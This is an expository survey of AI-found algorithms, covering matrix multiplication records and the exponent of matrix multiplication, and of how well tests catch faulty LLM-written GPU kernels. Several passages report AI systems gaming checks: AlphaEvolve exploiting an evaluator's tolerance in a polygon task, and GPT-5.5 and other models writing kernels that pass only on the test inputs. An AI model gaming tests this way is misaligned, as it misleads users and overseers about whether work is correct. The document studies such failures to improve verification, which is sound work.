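AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced in October 2022, treated the search for these formulas as a single-player game in which fewer multiplications earned a better score. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) compares the game to a Rubik's Cube, though the game offers vastly more moves at each step than the cube's 18. AlphaTensor's best-known result multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, it cut the count for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96. About a week later, two researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz cut the 5×5 count by one more multiplication, according to a news report reposted as Lifeboat's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI*. Davis (2025) writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that DeepMind has since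 conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end, because DeepMind could not extend the system beyond matrix multiplication.

AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, searched for shorter machine code for sorting three, four or five items, a task that larger sorting programs perform repeatedly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) reports that it cut the routine for three items from 18 instructions to 17. Such a routine only compares and moves items, so testing it on every possible ordering, including ties, proves it correct. The LLVM project adopted the code in its C++ standard library, where DeepMind measured gains of up to 70% on very short lists and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 items. This result reached more users than those from the other two systems. Neri improved on the three-item routine within months in *Shorter and faster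 than Sort3AlphaDev*.

FunSearch (2023) was the first of the three to use a language model. Its main result was a cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496. DeepMind had applied FunSearch to only four problems when it announced the system. Davis reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg and colleagues later extended it to two more classes of problem, after serious work to make the published code usable.

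### Forty-eight multiplications and their conditions

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. The language models wrote a search program, and that program found the formulas for the 48 multiplications.

Readers soon pointed to older methods that use no more multiplications. Winograd's, from 1968, relies on this identity:

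x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The left side is part of one entry in the matrix product, with the x values from a row of the first matrix and the y values from a column of the second. The term x₁x₂ depends only on the row, so it needs calculating only once per row, and y₁y₂ only once per column. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs 2 products that combine x and y values, and each of the 4 rows and 4 columns needs 2 products of its own, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. In 1970 Waksman reduced the count to 46.

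A method that used fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's to multiply a single pair of 4×4 complex matrices therefore existed 55 years earlier. But AlphaEvolve's method also works on blocks, and neither of the older methods does, because Winograd's identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is generally false for matrices. Novikov and colleagues' claim of the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years thus depends on its qualifier, "in this setting".

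Because the 48-multiplication method works on blocks, it can be applied repeatedly, and the reduction grows with each round. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five rounds take about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's algorithm. The exponent in the multiplication count falls from 2.807 to 2.792.

Davis raised a different objection, that the method uses complex numbers even when multiplying real matrices. The results are still correct, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes, but multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so Davis reckons the true count for real matrices is between 50 and 144. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) answered this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They transformed AlphaEvolve's formulas into an equivalent set with ordinary fractions as coefficients,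 which works in any number system that allows division by 2.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Numbers it works for | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | Any | Yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Any whose products ignore order | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | As Winograd, with division by 2 | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Modulo 2 only | Yes |
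| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Any with division by 2 | Yes |

### Who lowered the exponent in August 2026

Theorists care more about the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, than about 4×4 matrices. ω is the smallest power of n that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows with n. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most 2.807. By 2025 the best bound was 2.371339, and in August 2026 Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

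The bound comes from a theorem that Alman and colleagues proved in 2025. It turns the search for a better exponent into a numerical problem with thousands of adjustable parameters. Every valid setting of the parameters proves an upper bound on ω, and better settings prove smaller upper bounds. A proof doesn't require finding the best setting or trusting the program that searches for good ones.

People made the first part of the improvement by rewriting the problem to run in parallel on graphics processors and replacing the older solver with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. This let them use a finer version of the problem, with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. Their program improved the bound by about 0.000097.

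AlphaEvolve then edited that program. Each new version ran for about five hours on one GPU and was scored by the bound it reached. The edits raised the total improvement to about 0.000162, of which AlphaEvolve contributed roughly 40%. Some of that share may have come from extra computing time, because each version started from the best parameters its parent had found. Dupont and colleagues do not say how far the original program would have got if left running.

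To certify the result, they rounded the final parameters to exact fractions and recalculated everything, replacing each logarithm with a fraction above or below its true value, whichever could not overstate the result.

The new bound does not speed up any real program. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size but leaves out the constant factor, which for these methods is so large that ordinary multiplication is faster at any size a computer can hold. Even if all else were equal, the new bound would save 0.2% of the operations for matrices with a million rows, since 1,000,000^0.000162 is about 1.002.

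Dupont and colleagues call their gain comparable to most improvements of the past 40 years, which slightly overstates it. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists seven improvements between 1990 and 2025, and five of them were larger than theirs. Zadeh's paper, written with help from AI tools, lowered the bound again on 6 October, to 2.37115924.

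### The exponent is exactly 9/4

On the same day, OpenAI published a proof by its models that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This lowered the upper bound by about 0.121, about 750 times as much as the August paper did. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's proof showed that methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes must exist, but it did not construct any. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave one construction, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave another that uses only whole-number arithmetic. OpenAI's proof covered the complex numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the bound to every field,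 meaning every number system with the usual four operations.

Pass's version shows where the number 9/4 comes from. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c₊₁₎. Instead of doing c + 1 multiplications, they form the c differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁ and multiply each of those by A. If they then shift the results by successive powers of z and add them up, everything in the middle cancels, leaving

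AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎

When c is large enough, these two terms occupy different powers of z, so one can read off AP₁ and use it to work out the other products one by one. That gives c + 1 products from c multiplications, but each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the gain. The extra saving comes from an OpenAI construction that Pass generalised. It fits part of one more product into the unused powers between the two terms, so c multiplications give c + 2 results.

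Pass combines many copies of this trick into a set of formulas like Strassen's, for much larger blocks. The method reaches any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The 2/c accounts for the two extra results, and the numerator accounts for the cost of the longer polynomials. For large c, log(1 + x) is close to x, so the ratio of logarithms approaches 3/2 and the whole expression approaches 9/4. Pass describes the resulting algorithm as "galactic", the field's word for an algorithm whose hidden constants are enormous.

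In November OpenAI's models proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was even more shocked that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2, which he had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the Lean version covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the written theorem also allows division. This difference hardly matters, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

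No better exponent remains to be found, but the fewest multiplications needed for small matrices is still unknown. The written theorem also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying n×n matrices. For 4×4 matrices, that means at least 12, which is too low to settle whether 48 is the fewest possible.

### Other new algorithms of 2026

Small cases are easier for a single person with a model to improve. Multiplying 3×3 matrices takes 27 multiplications by the ordinary method, and since 1976 people have known how to do it with 23. Recent work has tried to reduce the number of additions that the 23-multiplication schemes also need. *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (Sidebottom, 2026) reduces it to 55. Claude models wrote the search tools, the Lean proof and much of the text under Sidebottom's direction.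 The paper cites schemes with 60, 58 and 56 additions, as well as another paper with 55 additions in its title, so which result counts as new may depend on a few weeks.

The new scheme uses 78 operations in total, while the ordinary method uses 45 (27 multiplications and 18 additions). Like Strassen's algorithm, it can reduce the work only when applied to blocks of larger matrices.

A team working with Gemini 4 agents improved a different kind of matrix multiplication, in which every entry is true or false. Such a matrix can record which cities have direct flights between them, and multiplying it by itself shows which cities a traveller can fly between with one change. Methods like Strassen's can solve this problem, but they rely on subtracting terms so that they cancel, and theorists have long wanted a fast "combinatorial" method that avoids this. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication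 in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (2026) presents one that is faster than the ordinary n³-step method by a factor that grows more quickly than any power of log n. People chose the problem and the general direction, the agents developed the algorithm and the proofs, and people then verified them.

The main theorems are formalised in Lean, but the formalisation assumes some published results. The machine check therefore covers the new argument but not those older results, which still rely on ordinary refereeing. The formalisation also counts steps in a simplified way instead of modelling a standard computer.

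### Success per problem and success per attempt

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. They report that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

It is unclear whether the 75% includes the 20%. Davis reads it that way, in which case AlphaEvolve fell short on a quarter of the problems. If the two groups are separate, it fell short on only about 5%. The second reading seems more likely, because Novikov and colleagues remark that many of the constructions in the 75% are probably already optimal and so can't be beaten. The matrix results are clearer. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, AlphaEvolve matched the record for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14, which leaves 2 where it did worse.

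Success rates per attempt are far lower, because each problem gets thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that AlphaEvolve generated 2,000 programs per problem and that all problems were equally hard. The formula for at least one hit then converts a 20% chance of a new record per problem into a 0.011% chance per program, or about 1 in 9,000. In reality, the chance is zero on problems where the known result is already optimal, so it must be higher on some of the others.

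In November 2025 Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues published a larger study, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

Some high scores in this study came from faults in the evaluator. Terence Tao, a co-author, described on his blog a task to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners so close together that the differences were too small to register. Tao and his co-authors had to work considerably to close such loopholes, for instance by using exact arithmetic or by always assuming the worst case within the measurement error. A success rate per problem is only meaningful if somebody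 has looked at the winning answers, because a long search tries thousands of candidates against the same evaluator and needs to find a loophole only once.

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Xie examined 38 prominent groups and found that 19 had a Lean version of the main result. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none with a Lean version, after a sign error came to light. That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, but it counts only those withdrawn within weeks, so the true error rate could well be higher. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, so the release doesn't show how many problems its models tried without success.

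### Davis's criticisms

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, commented on AlphaEvolve within weeks of its announcement. Several things impressed him, including the range of problems and the drop from millions of model outputs to thousands, but he had doubts about how much the mathematical results meant.

Davis accepted that the problems were meaningful, because Tao, Ellenberg and Gómez-Serrano had suggested them, but objected to how DeepMind selected which results to publish. It reported only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record and left out the rest "to avoid clutter". Without the full list, no one could tell whether the system had tried, for example, the kissing problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one) in every dimension or only in 11 dimensions, where the known upper and lower bounds are far apart. The study of 67 problems largely addresses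 this objection, because it names its problems and includes cases where AlphaEvolve failed to improve on published results.

Davis also asked how much expert time the results had taken, how many settings the team had tried and how much computing it had used, for failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve has many adjustable parts, and a system that works only after weeks of expert tuning is much less useful than one that works straight away. This question has been answered less fully. Georgiev and colleagues write that such searches often need less preparation and computing than traditional methods. That is encouraging, but it isn't a count of the hours and failed runs behind each record. Outsiders can at least measure the time and computing themselves with the open-source OpenEvolve, which appeared as Davis was finishing his comments.

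Davis's main example when discussing significance was the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, beating the record of 592. The best proven upper bound is 868, so the gain closed about 0.4% of the gap. Davis thought the two papers behind the earlier record were more interesting, because one studied symmetry and the other improved a general optimisation method. Both might lead to further results, while a single arrangement found by search may not.

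The 48-multiplication method has held up better. Davis suspected it had little practical or theoretical value, and he was right about its practical value. But Dumas and colleagues turned the formulas into a more general method within weeks, which suggests the result was of some use to other researchers.

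## What passing tests shows about a generated program

A computer can check that a formula for multiplying matrices holds for every possible input, but most optimised programs only have to pass a set of tests. GPU kernels are a good case for judging how reliable such tests are, because language models write many of them and several groups have rechecked kernels that had already passed. The share found faulty ranges from about 1% to 62%, depending on where the kernels came from and what the second check counted as a fault.

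### KernelBench's check

Much of this work uses *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 250 tasks. In each task, a language model has to write a faster replacement for neural-network code written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The code ranges from one matrix multiplication to a whole model. KernelBench runs both versions on five random inputs of the same shape (arrays of numbers with the same dimensions) and compares the outputs.

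The outputs do not have to be identical, since rounding depends on the order of additions. A kernel passes if every number in its output satisfies

|kernel's value − PyTorch's value| ≤ a + r × |PyTorch's value|

In the original version, a and r are both 0.01. A later version uses 0.0001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers.

Ouyang and colleagues chose to test each kernel on five inputs after running 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels were correct every time and 19 gave wrong values every time, so the other 95 inputs made no difference. All 100 inputs had the same shape and came from the same random distribution, so the experiment shows only that more tests of the same kind add little. It doesn't show what a different kind of test would find.

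### Wrong kernels that pass

Softmax, a standard step in language models, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each share is e raised to one of the numbers, divided by the sum of e raised to each of them. Suppose a broken kernel returns zero for every share. For a list of four equal numbers, each correct share is 0.25, so the kernel is off by 0.25. The original tolerance for each share is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so the kernel fails the test.

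KernelBench's softmax task, however, uses lists of 393,216 numbers, so the average share is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The broken kernel is off by only that much, and the tolerance is still about 0.01, so it passes every time, as Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker*.

A kernel that returns only zeros still passes under the later version's tighter tolerance of 0.0001. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026), presented at a workshop of the programming-languages conference PLDI, gives a short proof. The test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no share can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007, which is far below the tolerance. One remedy is to divide the total error by the size of the correct answer, as *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) does. By that measure, a kernel that returns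 only zeros always has an error of 100%.

The range of the inputs causes a different problem when testing ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If every test input is positive, a kernel can pass by returning its input unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote such a kernel, with a recorded speedup of 374x. The kernel took this shortcut only when the input had the same shape as in the test, and otherwise ran a correct ReLU. Testing other shapes would therefore have missed the shortcut, but a single negative number in an input of the original shape would have exposed it.

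Martínez and Sorensen found three more faulty softmax kernels that pass the tests. One lacks a barrier, where parallel threads wait for each other before reading shared results. Another skips half the output, and the third stores every value one place too far to the right. These are serious errors, but some of the faulty kernels in their study came from deliberately breaking correct ones, and the talk gives no overall error rate.

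The paper also reports correct kernels that fail tests. A textbook matrix-vector multiplication differed from PyTorch's answer by up to 53.5 because it added about a million products in a different order. Replacing the plain addition with a method that tracks the rounding error reduced the difference to about 0.03. Five generated matrix multiplications failed only because their default arithmetic kept fewer digits, and all five passed at full precision.

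### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

The largest of the rechecks is Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, from August 2026. They started with a public collection of 8,920 worked examples for training a model to write kernels, and picked out 3,134 that perform operations such as matrix multiplication, softmax and sums. They then dropped kernels that had no recorded speedup, had no decimal inputs, or failed to compile because of software versions, which left 2,638. The collection does not record whether a kernel is correct, so they took a recorded speedup as evidence that the pipeline that produced the kernel had accepted it.

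The verifier has twelve checks. Two of them, on gradients and hardware limits, require information that this collection lacks. The other ten gave these results.

| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Share of the kernels it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Infinities and NaNs (invalid numbers) appear in the output wherever PyTorch has them | 868 | 34.2% |
| Values are right on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
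| The kernel works on other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Running totals keep full precision when the inputs are 16-bit numbers | 352 | 13.8% |
| Reordering a sum causes no more error than rounding explains | 351 | 13.7% |
| The kernel works in 32-bit and both common 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Numbers extremely close to zero get the same treatment as in PyTorch | 238 | 9.3% |
| A sum designed to expose a bad order of addition comes out right | 136 | 5.3% |
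| Five runs on the same input give identical output | 126 | 4.9% |
| The output is on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

In total, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one check, and 1,043 (39.5%) failed in a way that involves no tolerance, so an overly tight threshold can't explain those failures. These 1,043 kernels lost an infinity or a NaN, gave different answers on different runs, overwrote their own earlier results, or crashed.

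Shah and Shrestha also ran a copy of KernelBench's original check on the same kernels. Of the 2,472 that passed, 1,487 (60%) failed the audit. Only 14 kernels passed the audit but failed KernelBench's check. With the tolerance tightened to 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed KernelBench's check but failed the audit, so most of the disagreement comes from what the two checks test rather than how precise an answer they require.

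### The auditors' four defences

Shah and Shrestha give four answers to the objection that the audit's checks are so strict that almost any kernel would fail.

They put seven of their own kernels through the same checks, and all seven passed. This is limited evidence, because they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances, and the check on other shapes applied to only one. They also added errors of known size to correct kernels to confirm that each tolerance lies above ordinary rounding error and below the error from a real mistake. The margins were wide except in the check with the specially designed sum, where the error from a real mistake was only 1.2 times the tolerance.

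The auditors' third defence is that their copy of KernelBench's check agreed with KernelBench's own code on 98.5% of the 1,030 kernels they compared. This supports their count of the kernels that KernelBench accepts, but it doesn't show that they were right to reject those kernels. The comparison also seems to have used the tighter tolerance, because both programs rejected 171 of the 1,030 kernels, while the looser check rejected only 166 in the entire set.

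The most informative defence is a manual review of 31 kernels that KernelBench accepted and the audit rejected. Sixteen were plainly broken, 8 had real errors that count only under a tight tolerance, and 7 fell outside the audit's scope. One matrix multiplication returned the same piece of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the last. Its recorded 4.04x speedup came from that shortcut. Another kernel turned ordinary inputs of one million into NaN. Shah and Shrestha chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so the proportions do not apply to all 1,487 disputed kernels, but they suggest that closer review would overturn some of the rejections.

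### Whether a user would call these errors

Most of the 39.5% comes from the requirement about infinities and NaNs. Without it, 229 kernels (8.7%) remain. Of these, 126 gave different output on different runs, 62 failed to run, 25 overwrote earlier results and 16 caused a GPU error during the checks. Some of the 62 appear to have failed because of the software version, and leaving out that group lowers the share to 6.5%. The broader figure of 62.1% falls to 42.9% without that requirement.

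A kernel can lose a NaN by accident. In CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, the standard maximum function returns 0 when given 0 and NaN. A ReLU kernel that uses this function therefore turns NaN into 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

Someone training a model would probably count this as an error. A NaN is often the first visible sign that a calculation has gone wrong, and a kernel that hides it lets training continue on bad numbers. Shah and Shrestha found two bugs in their own kernels because those kernels passed the NaNs on. Some programs also use minus infinity deliberately, for instance to exclude part of a list from a softmax. But someone who runs a finished model on well-behaved inputs may never encounter either value. Shah and Shrestha accept that a kernel's author may not have intended to support these values, but they argue that each kernel is presented as a drop-in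 replacement for a particular PyTorch module and so should behave as that module does.

Some of the other requirements are open to dispute too. Zhang and colleagues consider building a kernel for one shape a legitimate optimisation, and keep the shapes fixed in their own tests. Many production kernels treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero to save time, so Shah and Shrestha leave that check out of the 39.5%. 608 kernels produced wrong values on finite inputs, which is harder to excuse, although the inputs went up to a million. For a user with one fixed shape and ordinary numbers, the share of faulty kernels is probably well below 42.9%, but the audit can't give an exact figure because it doesn't separate ordinary inputs from extreme ones.

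The rate also depends heavily on the source of the kernels. The kernels in the original audit all came from one training collection, not from the strongest current models. Shah and Shrestha repeated the audit on 213 kernels that the AI company Sakana AI had published and marked as correct. All 213 failed on precision because they support only 32-bit numbers, and 43 (20.2%) also failed at least one other check. Of these 43, 37 failed on a new shape and only one gave wrong values on varied inputs.

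### Testing the tests with planted errors

Another way to evaluate a check is to break correct kernels on purpose and count how many of the broken ones pass. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, did this in a small test of 15 correct kernels and nine with planted errors. The errors imitate mistakes that language models are known to make, such as omitting a square root or overwriting a total instead of adding to it. All nine passed the usual kind of check, which uses one fixed shape. Sarkar's own check, which varies the shapes and compares the output with a more precise calculation, caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels.

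One planted error shows why the choice of input shapes matters. A softmax kernel filled the unused places at the end of a row with 0 instead of minus infinity. It passed all 10 tests with regular sizes but failed 6 of 10 with awkward ones, such as a row of three numbers.

Sarkar acknowledges that the study can't show how often real models make such errors, because he chose how many broken kernels to include. The study is also too small to measure precisely how reliably his check catches them. A check that caught only 72% of these errors would still catch nine out of nine about 5% of the time.

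Du and colleagues used the same approach on a much larger scale. They took correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and produced 10,303 altered versions by applying simple rules meant to break them, such as changing a plus to a minus or deleting a barrier. Some versions did not compile and others behaved just like the original, so the team counted only the 7,384 for which it had found a valid input that exposes the fault. With KernelBench's own inputs and original tolerance, 1,248 of these faulty kernels (16.9%) still passed.

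| Type of planted fault | Example | Share that KernelBench missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus instead of minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 14.4% |
| Meaning of the operation | Wrong choice between tied values | 14.9% |
| Boundaries | Last few items skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Barrier removed | 27.8% |
| Precision | 16-bit number used for a 32-bit total | 78.6% |

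Arithmetic faults change almost every output, so nearly any input reveals them. Boundary faults often go undetected because the test sizes divide evenly among the GPU's groups of threads, so the code for leftover items never runs. Most precision faults fall within the test's tolerance, and many users would accept them. Excluding precision faults, the check misses about 14.6% of faults.

A few well-chosen inputs are much better at catching faults than a larger number of random ones. Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the faults with two inputs per task, usually one random and one aimed at a likely weakness. When they chose the inputs using only half of the faults, they caught 94.8% of the other half.

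Harsher test inputs can cause correct kernels to be rejected, because large numbers of mixed sign can make two correct kernels disagree by more than the tolerance. Du and colleagues rebuilt Sarkar's method from its description, and their version rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own run rejected none, so the rebuilt version may differ from the original in ways that affect the results.

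Some recent systems for writing kernels already test more widely. *AutoKernel* (2026) tries 8 to 10 sizes in three number formats, then extreme values, three repeated runs and awkward sizes such as 1,023. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reruns each new best kernel on sizes and values outside the benchmark, and repeats this with many random inputs before submitting the final version. The test program can also have bugs. For a while, *CompoundingKernel*'s scorer counted a kernel as correct even if it had run only some of the required tests.

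### From missed faults to wrong kernels

The share of accepted kernels that are wrong depends on both the model and the check. If 90 of a model's 100 kernels are correct and the check misses 17% of the other 10, about 2% of the accepted kernels are wrong. If only 50 are correct, about 14% are wrong. Both estimates assume that a model's mistakes are as easy to catch as the planted ones, but shortcuts like GPT-5.5's ReLU are probably harder to catch.

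In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, write a kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, retrying until each one passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the 100 kernels were empty. They were supposed to compute ELU and hardtanh, two functions that leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. A program that returned its input would pass on test data in that range, which may be how these two passed, although Vedadi Gargary and colleagues could not say why the model produced them.

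They then examined 29 of the others more closely. Fifteen matched PyTorch's output bit for bit, and a formal checker proved 11 more equivalent to the original in exact arithmetic. The results for the other three were inconclusive, because two used an instruction the checker did not support and one relied on an approximation. At least 2% of the 100 accepted kernels were therefore wrong, and the true share could be higher because 69 did not get the full examination.

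Zhang and colleagues retested kernels from seven leading models of spring 2026. They kept the original inputs and added three copies, with every number multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. They also set the tolerance to 0.001. The new inputs affected the results on 14% of the problems. Each model still produced at least one correct kernel in five attempts on 88% to 98% of problems, though many of those kernels were slower than PyTorch's.

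Two language models then read the code of the 453 kernels that had passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed that four of them exploited the test inputs. Those four are 0.9% of the fast kernels, which is again a minimum because it counts only cases that both models flagged. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found that correctness was overestimated by 31% on KernelBench's single-operation tasks. These figures differ from Shah and Shrestha's partly because of stronger models and partly because of narrower tests, since Zhang and colleagues did not try infinities, NaNs or other shapes.

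### Using the slow program as the answer key

KernelBench's check is a form of differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. This suits optimisation well because the slow original program already gives the right answers, so nobody has to work out the expected results by hand. In the duplicate-finding example, the nested loops could supply the right answer for any list.

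Ye, Ma and colleagues used this idea to repair faulty optimisations of C++ programs from programming contests (*A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, 2026). Their method, anchor verification, has three stages.

1. A language model reads the slow program and writes test inputs, including edge cases.
2. The slow program runs on those inputs, and its outputs become the expected answers.
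3. The fast program runs on the same inputs. If it fails, the model sees the error and tries to fix the code.

Ye and colleagues generated the fast programs with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model they had trained further on pairs of slow and fast programs. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the inputs and made the repairs. The researchers compared the method with two alternatives, in which DeepSeek-V3 either generated a line-by-line explanation of the code or wrote complete tests, including the expected answers. Each method used one round of repair.

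| Method | Correct | Correct and at least 10% faster | Mean speedup (failures count as 1x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.55% | 58.90% | 5.22x |
| The model explains the code line by line | 65.64% | 64.11% | 5.63x |
| The model writes inputs and expected answers | 69.53% | 66.26% | 5.81x |
| Anchor verification | 74.54% | 71.06% | 6.08x |

Another experiment measured how much the correct outputs help. DeepSeek-V3 again wrote the inputs separately, but it predicted the slow program's outputs instead of running the program. About 16% of its predictions were wrong, and 70.86% of the programs were correct. Running the slow program therefore accounts for 3.7 of the 13 percentage points gained, and the rest comes from having tests and a chance to repair the code. Correct outputs matter more with more rounds. After five rounds, anchor verification reached 79.24%, while the method with model-written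 tests had almost stopped improving at 71.57%.

The mean speedup rose because more programs worked. Even before the repairs, about 96% of the correct programs were at least 10% faster than the original, so correctness was the main obstacle. "Correct" means passing every test in the benchmark, so some of the 74.54% may contain errors that those tests miss.

Ye and colleagues call the loss of correctness that comes with optimisation an "optimization tax". The effect is clearest in GPT-4's results. When the prompt simply asked for optimisation, 75% of its programs were correct and the mean speedup was 1.19x. When the prompt asked it to reason first about how to make the program faster, the mean speedup rose to 1.37x, but only 49% of its programs were correct.

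Different training data can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Earlier data paired successive versions of a program by the same programmer, which mostly differ in small ways. Ye and colleagues instead paired solutions by different programmers, which often use different algorithms. With one attempt per program, the new data raised the share of correct programs from 47% to 62% and the mean speedup from 2.95x to 5.22x. With the best of eight attempts, the speedup rose from 4.11x to 7.22x, but the share of correct programs fell from 88% to 83%.

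Differential testing depends on the original program being right. If the slow program has a bug, a fast program that fixes it will fail. Contest programs are fairly safe because each has already passed the contest's tests, but numerical programs can be less reliable. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks, both whole neural networks, in which PyTorch's ordinary 32-bit answer differs from its more precise 64-bit answer by more than the tolerance, in one case for 9,379 output values. A kernel that calculated those values more accurately than PyTorch could therefore fail the test.

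## Proving that an optimised program is equivalent to the original

Unlike tests, which check only a sample of inputs, an equivalence proof covers every permitted input. AI agents can now write such proofs for some GPU kernels, though the proofs usually ignore rounding.

### What a proof takes for granted

With a proof assistant such as Lean, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, but people still have to trust the proof's assumptions.

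Anyone relying on a proof of equivalence has to trust the specification, which sets out which inputs are permitted, which outputs must match and what the original program does. If somebody leaves out a step when describing the original in Lean, the proof shows only that the new program matches the wrong description. People also have to trust the model of the machine, a mathematical account of what each instruction does and how threads share memory. If a real processor behaves differently, the theorem is still true of the model but may be false of the program that runs.

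Most proofs about GPU kernels treat numbers as exact, although a processor keeps only a limited number of digits, so they can miss large rounding errors. For example, if a kernel adds up 10,000 ones, one at a time, and keeps the running total as a 16-bit floating-point number, the total stops at 2,048. Just above 2,048 this format can represent only even numbers, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. One could still prove this kernel equivalent to a correct sum, because in exact arithmetic it returns 10,000.

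Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that most GPU optimisations reorder the arithmetic, so a proof of equivalence can't require identical rounding.

### A rewrite that fails on overflow

Suppose a compiler finds the expression (x × 2) / 2 and replaces it with x. For ordinary whole numbers this is correct and saves two operations. But processors store integers in a fixed number of bits. An unsigned 8-bit integer can only hold values from 0 to 255, and a larger result wraps round, which means the processor subtracts 256 until it fits. If x is 200, doubling it gives 400, which wraps to 144, and halving that gives 72, whereas the rewritten program returns 200.

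The two versions agree for every x up to 127 and disagree for every x from 128 to 255. With 32-bit integers, they agree for every x below about 2.1 billion, so a test suite of everyday numbers would not reveal the difference.

The rewrite is still correct if the program guarantees that the doubling never overflows. The LLVM compiler can record this guarantee with a "no unsigned wrap" flag on the multiplication. If a flagged multiplication overflows anyway, its result is "poison", a value that the program cannot rely on. The proof for the flagged version is short because, without overflow, doubling x gives exactly 2x, and half of 2x is x.

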